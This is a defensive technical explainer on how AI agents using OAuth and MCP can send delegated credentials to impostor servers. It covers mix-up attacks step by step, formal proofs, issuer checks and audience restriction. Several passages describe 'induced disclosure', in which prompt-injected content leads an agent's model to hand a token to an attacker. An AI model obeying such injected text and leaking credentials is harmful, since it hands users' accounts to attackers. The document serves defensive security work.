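# Preventing AI agents from leaking delegated credentials to impostor endpoints

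## Delegated credentials and the ways an agent can send them to the wrong server

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or booking a meeting, and other programs carry them out. The agent usually gets access to a user's accounts through a delegated credential, a secret such as a token or API key that lets software act for a person or organisation. Most of these secrets work for anyone who presents them. If an agent sends one to an impostor endpoint (a network address where an attacker receives credentials meant for an honest service), the attacker can use it to read the mailbox or alter the calendar.

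Software sent credentials to the wrong server before AI agents existed. Researchers have studied one form of the problem since 2015 in OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access online, and OAuth's designers have added several defences. How much these defences help an agent depends on how the credential reaches the impostor.

Suppose an assistant schedules meetings for a user and holds a token for the user's calendar service, calendar.example. It then comes across calendar-sync.example, which has a plausible name but belongs to an attacker.

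### How OAuth hands out access

Before OAuth, a person who wanted one service to use data held at another often had to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists problems with this. The outside service has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can revoke that access only by changing the password. In one example, a printing service needs a user's pictures from a photo-sharing site. Under OAuth, the user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a separate credential.

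Delegated access involves four parties. The user (the "resource owner" in the standard) owns the account. The client is the software that requests access and uses it. With an agent, the client is normally the host application around the model, not the model itself. The authorization server asks the user for consent and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data or function and accepts tokens for it. One company may run both servers, and one authorization server may issue tokens that several resource servers accept.

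For the assistant and the calendar, the main version of the login goes like this:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the calendar's authorization server. The request includes the client's identifier, the access it wants (the "scope", for instance reading events) and the address to which the browser should return.
2. The authorization server has the user log in and asks whether the assistant may have this access.
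3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, a short-lived value that works once. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server's token endpoint, the address where that server exchanges codes for tokens.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
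6. The client calls calendar.example and puts the access token in a header of the request, as `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token string.

The word "Bearer" in that header identifies the credential as a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor to version 2.0, defines this as a token that any party holding it can use in the same way as any other holder. The calendar checks that the token is valid but cannot tell who is presenting it. Whoever receives the token therefore has the same access the assistant had, within the token's scope and until it expires.

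Expiry helps somewhat, since access tokens are meant to be short-lived; the sample response in Hardt's text gives one an hour. After that, the client can trade a refresh token for a new access token without involving the user. The client should send the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to a resource server. In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), the consensus advice of the Internet Engineering Task Force, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent the full access that the user granted to the client.

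An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed string that a service issues to a customer. It typically works until someone revokes it, and it too works for any holder. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports second-hand figures that 45.6% of organisations running agents use shared API keys for them and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If these figures are roughly right, many deployed agents are not protected by OAuth's login defences, because a fixed key involves no login.

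One of those defences, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), is now a routine part of the flow. In step 3 the authorization code passes through the browser, where it can leak into a history file, a log or another app on the same phone. PKCE makes a leaked code useless on its own. Before step 1 the client generates a random secret, called the verifier, and sends only a hash of it with the request. In step 4 the client sends the verifier itself, and the authorization server hashes it and checks that the result matches the earlier hash. This lets the server confirm that the party redeeming the code is the one that began the login, but it does not let the client confirm which server it is talking to.

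### How a client finds its servers

In early OAuth deployments that gap hardly mattered. The developer wrote the servers' addresses into the client, and TLS, the encryption and certificate system behind secure web pages, confirmed that the client had reached them. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe how this changed as the same client came to work with many providers and began to establish its relationships with servers at run time. TLS can still confirm that the client has reached calendar-sync.example, but not that the client should have connected to it.

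Clients that find servers at run time rely on metadata, short documents that servers publish about themselves at standard paths. An authorization server's document gives its authorization and token endpoints and its issuer identifier, the URL that uniquely names it. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (Jones, Hunt and Parecki) defines a similar document for a resource server, which can list the authorization servers that issue tokens for it.

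Agents use both documents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In MCP, the tool server acts as OAuth's resource server. The client first calls the tool server without a token. The server rejects the request, often including the address of its metadata in the reply; if the address is missing, the client tries the standard paths. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) describes how the client uses this metadata to find the right authorization server. The client then fetches that server's metadata and begins the login. It must use PKCE, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop if the authorization server does not advertise PKCE support.

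The tool server that will receive the token also specifies where the user should log in. The standards require the client to check that the address in the tool server's document matches the address it is using, and that the issuer identifier in the authorization server's document matches the one it used to build that document's address. In the specification's example, a client that fetches a document from attacker.example and finds honest.example listed as the issuer must discard the document.

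These checks prevent one server from publishing metadata in another's name, but an impostor such as calendar-sync.example can pass all of them by publishing accurate metadata in its own name. Jones and colleagues leave the secure choice of an authorization server outside their specification for the general case and assume that the client has some means of making it. They warn that if the client chooses wrongly, an attacker may be able to sit undetected between it and a valid authorization server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the client records the expected issuer before the login and compares it with the issuer named in the response. The document includes a similar caveat that this comparison gives no protection if the expected value came from an unvalidated source.

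Much MCP use bypasses the protocol's authorization process, which is optional. Tool servers that run as programs on the user's machine should instead take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means an API key in a settings file or an environment variable.

### What an agent adds

The problems described so far can arise without a language model. An email program that can connect to any provider has the same trouble with discovery, and Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these concerns is unique to MCP. The first difference with agents is that one client may deal with many tool servers, each with its own authorization server, across several organisations. The July 2026 revision of the protocol responds with rules that OAuth specialists would recognise. For example, a client must now compare issuers whenever the authorization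 response names one, and must not reuse client credentials from one authorization server at another.

Agents also shift the choice of server from a person to a program. They find tools and other agents while running, and Ibrahim and Li (2026) conclude in *Overlaying Governance* that nobody can specify the boundary of such a system at design time. An assistant may choose several addresses in an afternoon, whereas an employee who installs a calendar app chooses one. The user may not be watching, because agents can keep working long after the user's last involvement. Tabata expects this long-running work to make refresh tokens more important.

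The text an agent's model reads can affect what the agent does next. An ordinary calendar client displays an event's description, but its code determines which data go to which address, whatever the description contains. Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that the model treats as instructions. Ibrahim and Li give the example of instructions hidden in a document that cause an agent to pass data to an outsider, and they argue that guardrails written into the prompt cannot reliably prevent this once the agent has powerful tools. Tabata's reassurance holds up well for the login but does not extend to prompt injection, because OAuth does not account for a client whose behaviour depends on the content it fetches.

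### Three routes to an impostor

**Confusion at login.** In a mix-up attack, a client that uses both an honest authorization server and an attacker's confuses the two. In the example, the user has connected the assistant to calendar.example and also to calendar-sync.example, which has its own authorization server. The calendar's authorization server issues a code, but the client has recorded the impostor as the server for that login and sends the code there. The main defence is the issuer check, in which the client compares the issuer named in the authorization response with the one it recorded at the start. Lodderstedt and colleagues require a mix-up defence only for clients that can interact with more than one authorization server, which will usually include agents that connect to tools through MCP.

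**A counterfeit resource server.** A client can get a genuine token from the right authorization server and still send it to an impostor. For example, an attacker tells the client that the calendar is at calendar-sync.example, the client presents its token there, and the attacker uses the token at the real server, calendar.example. Lodderstedt and colleagues link this danger to clients that receive the resource server's address at run time, which they consider typical of services with a standardised interface, such as calendaring. Jones and colleagues describe a related attack in which a malicious resource server prompts the client to request a token with a scope that an honest server uses, receives that token and reuses it at the honest server. They add that plain OAuth already allows this attack and that dynamically configured clients make it somewhat more likely.

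An issuer check does not detect a counterfeit resource server, because the token still comes from the right issuer. The standard defenses limit where a token can be used and who can use it. Audience restriction marks a token as valid at one named server, and every other server must refuse it. If the client requests a token for the impostor calendar-sync.example because it is about to send the token there, the real server, calendar.example, will refuse that token. Proof of possession requires whoever presents a token to show control of a secret key tied to it, and the impostor does not have the key.

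**Induced disclosure** occurs when injected content leads an agent to hand over a credential it already holds. The login may have finished weeks ago with the right servers, and the client may have the calendar's correct address on file. The agent reads content written by an attacker, and the model puts the credential into an outgoing message or tool call that ends up at calendar-sync.example. An issuer check doesn't help, because there is no authorization response left to examine. Audience restriction helps less than it does against a counterfeit resource server, because the token was issued for calendar.example, which will accept it from the attacker. The restriction only keeps the attacker from using the token anywhere else.

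A credential can leak by this route only if the model, or a tool it directs, can read it. In the MCP login, the client software receives the token and adds the header, so the model doesn't need to see the token. A key in a settings file is more exposed if the agent can open files or run commands. Proof of possession can still protect a disclosed token if the agent can neither copy the signing key nor use it on the attacker's behalf.

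When a model picks the addresses, it can be hard to tell a counterfeit resource server from induced disclosure. A useful test is whether the client software or the model put the credential in the request. If the client software attached it as part of a normal service call, the problem is the destination, and restrictions on the token can help. If the model included it in content it wrote, the problem is that the model had access to the credential.

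### The attackers that OAuth's designers had in mind

RFC 9700 describes five types of attacker, A1 to A5, that an OAuth deployment should withstand as far as practically possible. A1 and A2 are the basic types. A3 to A5 describe extra abilities, typically held by an attacker who is already an A1 or A2. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, July 2026 draft) extends the RFC's advice to threats found since its publication.

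| Attacker | What it can do | Route it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A1, web attacker | Runs its own websites, clients, authorization servers and resource servers, and can lure a user to any address. Cannot read messages meant for others. | All three |
| A2, network attacker | Also controls the network, and can read, block or forge whatever encryption does not protect. | Confusion at login, in a variant where the attacker alters the user's first request to the client |
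| A3 | Reads the authorization response, which contains the code. | Confusion at login |
| A4 | Reads the authorization request, which contains no code or token. | None by itself; it is the reason PKCE sends a hash and not the verifier |
| A5 | Obtains an access token. | A counterfeit resource server; induced disclosure by its result |

A1 needs very little and is enough to begin any of the three. The attacker puts up a server or publishes some text, and the victim's own software sends the credential, so the attacker does not have to break encryption or get inside the calendar's systems.

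Induced disclosure fits A5 only loosely. Lodderstedt and colleagues illustrate A5 with a compromised resource server, a misconfiguration that sends a token to the attacker's server, and a person tricked into using such a server. None of these examples covers an uncompromised, correctly configured client that gives its token away because of a paragraph it has just read. The closest they come is a warning that proof of possession gives weaker protection when client software is corrupted and the attacker obtains both the token and the key.

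They also leave out a stronger attacker from some of the formal research, who fully controls the token endpoint that the client uses. Their reason is that this models a misconfigured address, which authorization server metadata can prevent. This reasoning is sensible when the client starts from an issuer it has good grounds to trust. But in MCP, the client's search for the metadata can start from whatever tool server the agent has just found.

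## Formal analysis of the mix-up attack and of the issuer check

The mix-up attack is possible only when a client uses more than one authorization server and an attacker controls one of them. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, the attacker can either use OAuth's automatic registration procedure to register the client at their own server or break into a server the client already uses. Registration is probably the easier route for attacking agents, because any new tool server an agent connects to can specify its own authorization server.

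### The attack step by step

RFC 9700's description of the mix-up attack also assumes that the client stores the user's choice of authorization server in the session tied to the user's browser. It further assumes that the client gives every authorization server the same redirect URI, the address to which the browser returns after login. In the running example, the assistant's client has registered with the honest authorization server of calendar.example and with that of calendar-sync.example, which belongs to the attacker.

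1. The user starts a login with calendar-sync.example, for instance by clicking a button in the client.
2. The client notes in the session that this login is with calendar-sync.example and sends the browser to that server's authorization endpoint.
3. The attacker's server shows no login page. It redirects the browser at once to calendar.example's authorization endpoint, and in the request it swaps in the identifier that the client has at calendar.example.
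4. The user logs in at calendar.example and approves the request. Calendar.example issues an authorization code and sends it through the browser to the client.
5. The client looks at its session record, finds calendar-sync.example there, and sends the code to that server's token endpoint.
6. The attacker now has a code for the user's real calendar.

Calendar.example behaves correctly throughout, and every connection can have a valid certificate. The client identifier that the attacker needs in step 3 is public. The attack is possible because a plain OAuth 2.0 response contains a code but doesn't identify the server that issued it, so in step 5 the client can rely only on its own record.

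A vigilant user might notice in step 4 that the wrong service is asking for a login, but this offers little protection when the user's agent asks to connect one tool after another. The honest server may also skip the consent screen if the user approved the client before. Würtele and colleagues point this out in describing cross-toolkit account takeover, a generalisation of the mix-up attack.

How an attacker can use a stolen code depends on the client. A public client, such as a phone app, has no secret, so in the basic protocol anyone who holds its code can redeem it. A confidential client must present a secret that the attacker does not have. The attacker can instead try code injection, starting their own login at the same client and replacing the code that comes back with the stolen one. The client then redeems the stolen code with its own secret and attaches the attacker's session to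 the victim's account.

In the variant that RFC 9700 calls "mix-up with interception", the user picks the honest server, and an attacker on the network changes the choice before it reaches the client. The user still sees the login page they expected. This was the main version in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* by Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), on which the RFC's description is based. They defended the assumption of a network attacker because the opening request carries only the name of a provider, so neither users nor developers saw an obvious need to encrypt it. Browsers of the time also tried an unencrypted connection first when someone typed in an address. This argument is weaker for an agent application installed on the user's machine, where the choice of provider may never cross a network. The six steps above are more relevant to those clients because they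 need no control of the network.

Another variant applies to the implicit grant, an older login mode in which the authorization server returns an access token instead of a code. The client then sends the honest server's token to the attacker when it requests the user's profile from the attacker's server or calls the attacker's resource server. This is worse than leaking a code, because the attacker can use the token without redeeming anything first. Hardt and colleagues have removed the implicit grant from OAuth 2.1.

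### Why PKCE does not stop it

PKCE, which MCP clients must use, is meant to make a stolen code useless, but it does not stop this attack because the client itself gives the attacker the verifier. The attacker's server receives the login request in step 2, including the hash of the verifier, and passes it on to calendar.example, which ties the code to that hash. In step 5 the client sends the attacker both the code and the verifier, as it would to any token endpoint.

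A draft of the Model Context Protocol's security considerations gives this explanation in one sentence. It adds that resource indicators, which name the server where the client intends to use the token, do not help when the attacker's server handles the request before the honest one receives it. The protocol's page for the July 2026 revision keeps the requirement to defend against mix-up attacks but omits both explanations. This is unfortunate because a developer who has already implemented PKCE could easily think no further defense is needed.

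PKCE works better against code injection, because the stolen code belongs to the victim's login and the verifier to the attacker's, so the authorization server normally finds a mismatch. Lodderstedt and colleagues note an exception when the attacker can alter the hash in the victim's request. They consider that attack complex, but still tell developers to keep the authorization response away from attackers, and list the mix-up defences among the ways to do so.

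### The failed proof

Fett and colleagues found the mix-up attack while trying to prove OAuth secure. It was one of four attacks that prevented the proof. Earlier formal work was unlikely to find it. Bansal, Bhargavan and colleagues had examined OAuth with an automatic protocol checker and found flaws at Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, but their positive results, as Fett and colleagues describe them, assumed that each client used only one authorization server and that this server was honest.

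The 2016 analysis uses a general model of the web that the same researchers had developed earlier. The model represents browsers, web servers and DNS servers as processes, each with addresses, an internal state and rules for reacting to messages. Messages wait in a pool and can be delivered in any order, so a proof has to hold for every order. The browser model is unusually detailed and includes windows, embedded frames, cookies, scripts, redirects and several HTTP headers. The user is modelled as part of the browser and can follow links, go back, or start several logins at once.

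Cryptography is idealised, in a tradition named after Dolev and Yao. Messages are symbolic expressions, and equations determine what anyone can compute from them. For public-key encryption the equation is

dec(enc(x, pub(k)), k) = x

where x is the message, k a private key and pub(k) the public key that goes with it. Someone with k can recover x, and someone without it cannot. Within these limits the attacker is as capable as possible: the attacker process keeps every message it receives and can send anything it can derive from them. The model has a web attacker and a network attacker, which correspond to A1 and A2 in RFC 9700.

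Fett and colleagues used this model to analyze OAuth with all four of its login modes running side by side. Clients may or may not have secrets, and there can be any number of browsers, clients and authorization servers. The attacker can take over any of these at any time. The table lists the four attacks they found.

| Attack | What goes wrong | Fix | Where they confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-up | The client sends a code or token to the attacker's authorization server | Name the issuing server in the response | mod_auth_openidc, pyoidc |
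| 307 redirect | After the user submits a password, the authorization server redirects with HTTP status 307, and the browser sends the password on to a malicious client | Redirect with status 303, which drops the form data | mod_auth_openidc |
| State leak | The random value that ties a response to its login leaks through the browser's Referer header, and the attacker uses it to log the user in to the attacker's account | Accept the value once only, and limit what the header contains | Facebook's PHP software kit |
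| Naïve session integrity | The client relies on the redirect URI alone to tell servers apart, and the attacker's server returns the browser to an honest server's address with the attacker's own code | Record the user's choice in the session | nytimes.com |

The two programs in the first row, a module for the Apache web server and a Python library, handle the client's side of OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Each used a single redirect URI for all providers. The tests show that the mix-up attack works against real client code, but the researchers did not try to estimate how many clients were vulnerable in 2016. The OAuth and OpenID Connect working groups confirmed all four attacks.

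The last row of the table affects how a client can defend against the mix-up attack. To avoid relying on a session record that an attacker has manipulated, the client could drop the record and infer the server from the redirect URI. Fett and colleagues advise against this because the client would lose its only record of what the user wanted and would have to trust parameters that an attacker can easily forge.

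### What they then proved

With the four fixes in place, the proof went through for three properties.

The first property is authorization. Suppose an honest client can reach a resource that belongs to user u at authorization server i. Authorization requires that the attacker can obtain that resource only if i, u's browser, or a client to which u entrusted a password is corrupt. The unrepaired protocol violates this. In the six steps above, i is calendar.example, and it is honest, as are the browser and the client, yet the attacker reaches the calendar. It doesn't matter that calendar-sync.example is corrupt, because the only server for which the definition makes an exception is the one where the resource is.

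Authentication concerns services that use OAuth to log people in. It requires that the attacker cannot log in at an honest client as user u, with the same exceptions. In the code-based login, a client secret prevents the attacker from redeeming the code directly, so the authorization property still holds after a mix-up. However, the attacker can still inject the code and log in as the victim, which breaks authentication. On an agent platform, this would let a stranger operate the victim's connected calendar from their own account without ever seeing a token.

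Session integrity requires that a login finishes only if the user started one and that, if the authorization server is honest, it finishes under the identity the user chose. Fett and colleagues prove this only for web attackers, because a network attacker can violate the property whatever OAuth does, by planting cookies in the user's browser and logging the user in to the attacker's account.

These results depend on conditions that, according to the paper, real deployments may not meet. Honest clients and servers must not run untrusted third-party scripts, have vulnerabilities that let an attacker inject scripts, or have open redirectors (pages that forward a browser to any address given in a link). Every endpoint must use HTTPS, and each login must have a fresh random state value. Honest parties must not register addresses that belong to someone else.

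The model also leaves out some features of OAuth. Its access tokens never expire, which stands in for refresh tokens. This simplification is conservative, because a token that never expires is more useful to a thief. The lack of scopes matters more for agents. Every client in the model gets full access to the user's data, so the theorem does not capture the difference between an assistant that can only read a calendar and one that can also delete it.

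### The Malicious Endpoints attack and OpenID Connect

In 2015, before Fett and colleagues published their attack, Mainka, Mladenov and Schwenk described a "Malicious Endpoints" attack on OpenID Connect in an informal analysis. It has a similar outcome but exploits OpenID Connect's discovery mechanism, through which a client fetches a provider's addresses at run time. It also requires a weakness in the client that lets a hostile web page make the user's browser send the client a request the user never intended. Fett and colleagues regard the attack as related to theirs, and their fix covers it.

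The 2016 paper is broader because it locates the flaw in OAuth itself. Discovery is optional in OAuth, and a client can mix up two servers even if its developer entered every address by hand. The 2015 work may still be the closer precedent for agents, since MCP clients depend on discovery for nearly everything.

The 2016 theorem does not automatically extend to OpenID Connect, which adds further details, so the same three researchers published a separate formal analysis in 2017. They proved corresponding properties for OpenID Connect, again with countermeasures to the known attacks in place. Lodderstedt and colleagues cite its appendix and the 2015 paper for mix-up variants that misuse discovery or replay tokens. The ID token, a signed statement of who logged in and which server issued the statement, complicated the analysis. In some OpenID Connect modes it arrives with the code, so the client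 already has a trustworthy issuer name to compare. Fett and colleagues found that the attack still worked in the mode that combines codes and direct tokens, although the attacker had to get around the extra checks.

### Naming the issuer

The fix is for each authorization server to add the missing information, its own identity, to the response in a form that the attacker cannot influence. *OAuth 2.0 Mix-Up Mitigation* (Jones, 2016) put this into a draft standard. The final version, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207; Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022), defines a response parameter called `iss` that contains the server's issuer identifier.

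The issuer check stops the attack before step 5. Calendar.example includes its identifier in the response, and the client compares it, character by character, with the issuer it recorded in step 2. Because that issuer was calendar-sync.example, the client must abandon the login without sending the code anywhere. The client applies the same check to error messages.

The `iss` value is unsigned, so anyone able to alter the response could change it. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain that this is acceptable because, in a mix-up attack, the client generally receives the honest server's response unaltered. An attacker who could tamper with that response could also read the code in it, and so would not need a mix-up.

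The comparison doesn't prevent the attack if the client stores only the address of the authorization endpoint to which it sent the browser. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that an attacker can declare the honest server's authorization endpoint as their own while declaring a token endpoint under their control. The browser then goes straight to calendar.example and the stored address looks right, but the client still sends the code to the attacker. An issuer identifier avoids the problem because it identifies both endpoints through the metadata document that lists them.

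Two servers must therefore never share an issuer identifier. If a client allowed someone to set up a server by hand with calendar.example's issuer and a different token endpoint, the comparison would succeed without preventing the attack. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett forbid clients from accepting the same issuer identifier for more than one authorization server. Clients that use metadata compare against the issuer in the server's document. Clients that do not use metadata need another arrangement, such as a fixed expected value for each server, and the RFC leaves the details to them.

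A response may also arrive without `iss`, since servers built before 2022 do not send it and many later ones are not required to. A server's metadata can indicate that it sends the parameter. A client that works with both kinds of server must record which ones indicate this and reject any response from them that lacks the parameter. For other servers, the RFC lets the client either accept a response without `iss` or refuse to work with the server.

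### A separate redirect URI for each server

The older alternative needs no new parameter. The client uses a different redirect URI for each issuer and checks that a response arrived at the URI for the issuer in its session record. In the example, calendar.example returns the browser to the URI that the client registered there. The session record lists calendar-sync.example, which has a different URI, so the client stops.

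Würtele and colleagues stress that separate addresses give no protection without the comparison. Even with it, the defence has a known weakness. Because client registration is often open to anyone, an attacker can register a new client at the honest server under the redirect URI that the victim's client had assigned to the attacker's server, and then use the new client's identifier in step 3. The browser then returns to the address in the session record, so the check passes. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore recommend this defence only where no better one is available.

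It also works badly in some ecosystems. They give the example of open banking schemes in which a client registers once for many issuers and so cannot have a different address for each. MCP appears to be heading toward a similar problem. Its preferred registration method has the client publish a single document about itself that any authorization server can fetch, and a fixed document cannot easily list a separate address for every server an agent may later encounter.

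The two defences also require changes from different parties. Separate addresses let the client's operator protect every login without waiting for anyone else to support a new parameter, although existing registrations have to change. The issuer check only requires an authorization server to add one constant value to each response, but the client gains nothing until the honest server does so. An agent platform that connects to hundreds of older services might reasonably use separate addresses for now, despite the remaining vulnerability.

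### The check in MCP and in OAuth 2.1

MCP adopted the issuer check in its July 2026 revision. Lauber (2026) had proposed it in March as enhancement proposal 2468, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. As "Recommend" in the title suggests, the rule is a compromise. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, authorization servers should send `iss`, and clients must check it. In internet standards, "must" is binding but "should" allows exceptions, so a server with a good reason may omit `iss`.

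The client stores the expected issuer in the same record as the PKCE verifier for that login. When the response arrives, and before the code goes to any token endpoint, the client follows these rules:

| Does the server's metadata announce `iss`? | Is `iss` in the response? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
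| No, or not mentioned | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No, or not mentioned | No | Proceeds |

In RFC 9207, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett advise clients to discard a response that contains `iss` if the server has not announced that it sends the parameter, but they allow exceptions under local policy. MCP makes such an exception to accommodate servers that start sending `iss` before they update their metadata. This does not weaken security, because a wrong issuer still fails the comparison.

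Clients must compare the two addresses exactly as written, so `https://calendar.example` and `https://calendar.example/` count as different issuers. A server operator's carelessness may therefore cause legitimate logins to fail, but this leaks nothing. If the issuer in an error response does not match, the client must neither act on the error nor show it to the user.

The defence is weakest in the bottom row, where neither the metadata nor the response mentions `iss` and the client proceeds as clients did before 2016. A client cannot protect its important accounts by checking that their servers announce the parameter, because the metadata in the left-hand column belongs to the server recorded for this login, which in a mix-up is the attacker's. Protection has to come from the response, which the honest server writes. The draft of Model Context Protocol's security considerations states that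 the defence relies on honest servers sending `iss` and does not protect a server that omits it. The requirement that clients check `iss` is therefore only as effective as the recommendation that servers send it.

According to the specification, a later revision is expected to change that "should" to a "must". The September 2026 draft of OAuth 2.1 (Hardt et al.) already requires authorization servers to include `iss` in every authorization response, including errors, and lets the client choose its own mix-up defence. Version 2.1 is still a draft, and the working group plans to submit it for approval in December 2026. MCP's July revision refers to draft 13, but the requirement was added in draft 16. An authorization server can therefore comply with MCP's current text and still leave its users exposed.

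The recorded issuer must also be authentic, which depends on the client's earlier check of the server's metadata. Without that check, a metadata document fetched from calendar-sync.example could name calendar.example as its issuer but list the attacker's token endpoint. The client would record calendar.example as the issuer and later receive the same name, so the issuer comparison would succeed and the client would still send the code to the attacker.

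Even a correct issuer check establishes only that the response came from the server the client meant to use. If the user creates an account at calendar-sync.example, a hostile tool server, and connects the assistant to it, the issuer rightly matches and the connection works.

### What kind of client the theorem covers

In the formal model, a client either follows fixed rules or has been corrupted and behaves as the attacker wishes. An agent under prompt injection fits neither case well, because its software may follow the standards exactly at login and its model may still give the token away later. To represent this, one would have to treat the client as corrupt from that point on. The authorization property protects only what honest clients can reach, so the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees anything about the agent's token once its model has been induced to disclose it.

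The counterfeit resource server falls outside the analysis for another reason. Fett and colleagues model the authorization server and the resource server as a single party, the identity provider, so there is no separate resource server to which an honest client could mistakenly send a genuine token.

The theorem is strong evidence of protection against confusion at login, provided that ordinary code handles the login. If the host application makes the requests, compares the issuers and keeps the authorization code and token away from the model, its behaviour is about as predictable as the proof assumes. Some developers may instead let the model handle the login itself, reading the response and calling the token endpoint with a general-purpose web tool. The proof does not apply then, because whether the model checks the issuer depends on what it has just read.

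## What analysis shows about restricting a token to one server

A client can log in at the right authorization server, pass the issuer check and still present its new token to a counterfeit resource server. Audience restriction is meant to make that token useless to the attacker. The theorem of Fett and colleagues doesn't cover this defence, but Lodderstedt and colleagues argue for it informally in RFC 9700. Their argument is simple enough to check by hand, and it holds if the client, the authorization server and the real resource server all do what the defence requires.

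### How the audience gets into the token

A plain OAuth request names a scope, such as reading events, but not the server where the client will use the token. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig (2020) filled this gap in RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, which defines a `resource` parameter for that server's URL. Suppose the calendar's tool server is at `https://calendar.example/mcp`. The assistant's client would send the user's browser to an address like this one, shown here with line breaks and without the random values:

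```
https://calendar.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=assistant-app
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &scope=events.read
  &state=...
  &code_challenge=...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcalendar.example%2Fmcp
```

The client repeats `resource` when it exchanges the code for a token, and the authorization server writes the URL into the token as its audience. Many authorization servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of fields, or "claims". For the calendar they might be:

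```
{
  "iss": "https://calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-1842",
  "client_id": "assistant-app",
  "scope": "events.read",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example/mcp",
  "exp": 1796428800
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `sub` the user, `exp` the expiry time and `aud` the audience. A thief can read these claims but cannot change `aud` without invalidating the signature. The resource server must compare `aud` with its own identity on every request. If the token is a random string instead of a JWT, the server must look up the audience, usually by asking the authorization server.

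Restricting a token to one server requires no cryptography on the client's side, which makes it easier to adopt than proof of possession. However, an assistant with thirty tool servers needs thirty separate tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow a token for a small set of servers where one per server is not feasible. Every server in the set then accepts the token, so an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

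### A token requested for the impostor

Suppose the client is given an impostor's address, calendar-sync.example, as the address of the user's calendar. The impostor's metadata lists the real calendar's authorization server, so the user sees the genuine login page and approves. The client has set the `resource` parameter to `https://calendar-sync.example` because it will send the token there.

If the authorization server knows the URLs of all its resource servers, it can refuse to issue a token for `https://calendar-sync.example`. Otherwise it issues one with that URL as the audience. The client sends this token to the impostor, who presents it at calendar.example. The calendar finds another server's URL in `aud` and refuses the request, so the attacker has tricked the client and the user but can't use the token at any server worth attacking.

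Refusal at the authorization server is the better outcome because it stops the login and gives someone a reason to investigate. This suits a company that runs all its own resource servers, but it is less suited to an open market of tool servers, where outside developers may add servers that the authorization server does not recognize.

The defence depends on the audience being the URL that the client actually contacts. An attacker can copy a service's name, description and list of scopes, but has to use a different address to receive the token. RFC 9700 also permits logical names as audiences, such as "calendar", but these would not stop phishing. The client would request a "calendar" token and send it to the impostor, and the real calendar server would then accept it from the attacker because the audience matches. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest using the fingerprint of the server's TLS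 certificate instead of the URL. This would also catch an attacker who spoofs the genuine URL with a valid certificate from another certificate authority, and it would hide the URLs the client visits from the authorization server.

The client must also get the URL from the right place. A tool server's metadata document has a `resource` field containing the server's identifier, and a developer might naturally copy that field into the token request. If the impostor's document listed `https://calendar.example/mcp` there, the client would request a token for the real calendar and then send it to the impostor. The address check in RFC 9728, the resource metadata standard by Jones, Hunt and Parecki, prevents this. The client compares the field with the identifier it used to build the document's address or, if it learned that address from a rejected request, with the URL of that request. If the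 two are not identical, the client must not use the document.

The protection also depends on how specific the URL is. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should give the most specific address they can, but a bare host, `https://mcp.example.com`, and a path on that host are both valid. If a hosting company puts many developers' tool servers under one host name and its tokens name only that host, a hostile developer could probably take a token sent to their own server and use it at another developer's.

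### A token already issued for the real server

In the second case, the client already has the token shown above, and everything about the token is correct. Injected text then leads the agent to include it in a message to calendar-sync.example. The attacker presents the token at calendar.example, which serves the request because the signature is valid and the audience matches.

Restricting a token to one server still helps when an authorization server works with several resource servers, such as the separate email, storage and video servers in an RFC 9700 example. An unrestricted token might work at all three, but a token whose audience is one of them works only there.

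How much it helps to restrict a token to one server depends on what that server can do. If the server only keeps a calendar, a leaked token doesn't expose the user's mail. But some MCP tool servers may give access to mail, files and contacts through a single URL, and restricting a token to one of those hardly limits the damage. The token's scope then has to limit it, and Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend restricting tokens to particular actions as well as particular servers.

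Under MCP's scope rules, clients should request only the scopes they need. But when a tool server asks for an additional permission during a session, the rules have the client request the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent's token for a given server therefore tends to gain permissions during a session, and a leak late in a long session exposes more than a leak at the start.

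A client can also cause the second case without a model's involvement. For example, a host application might store its tokens under service names instead of URLs. If someone changes the address stored under "calendar" to the impostor's, the application will send the old token to the impostor with its next calendar request. A client that treats every new URL as a new server, and requests a new token for it, stays within the first case.

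### Refresh tokens and API keys

A client sends its refresh token to the authorization server, so no resource server checks that token's audience. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that refresh tokens are not tied to a specific resource as access tokens can be. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the authorization server to bind each refresh token to the scopes and resource servers that the user approved. If the user approved mail and calendar together, a thief who can use the stolen refresh token can still get access tokens for both.

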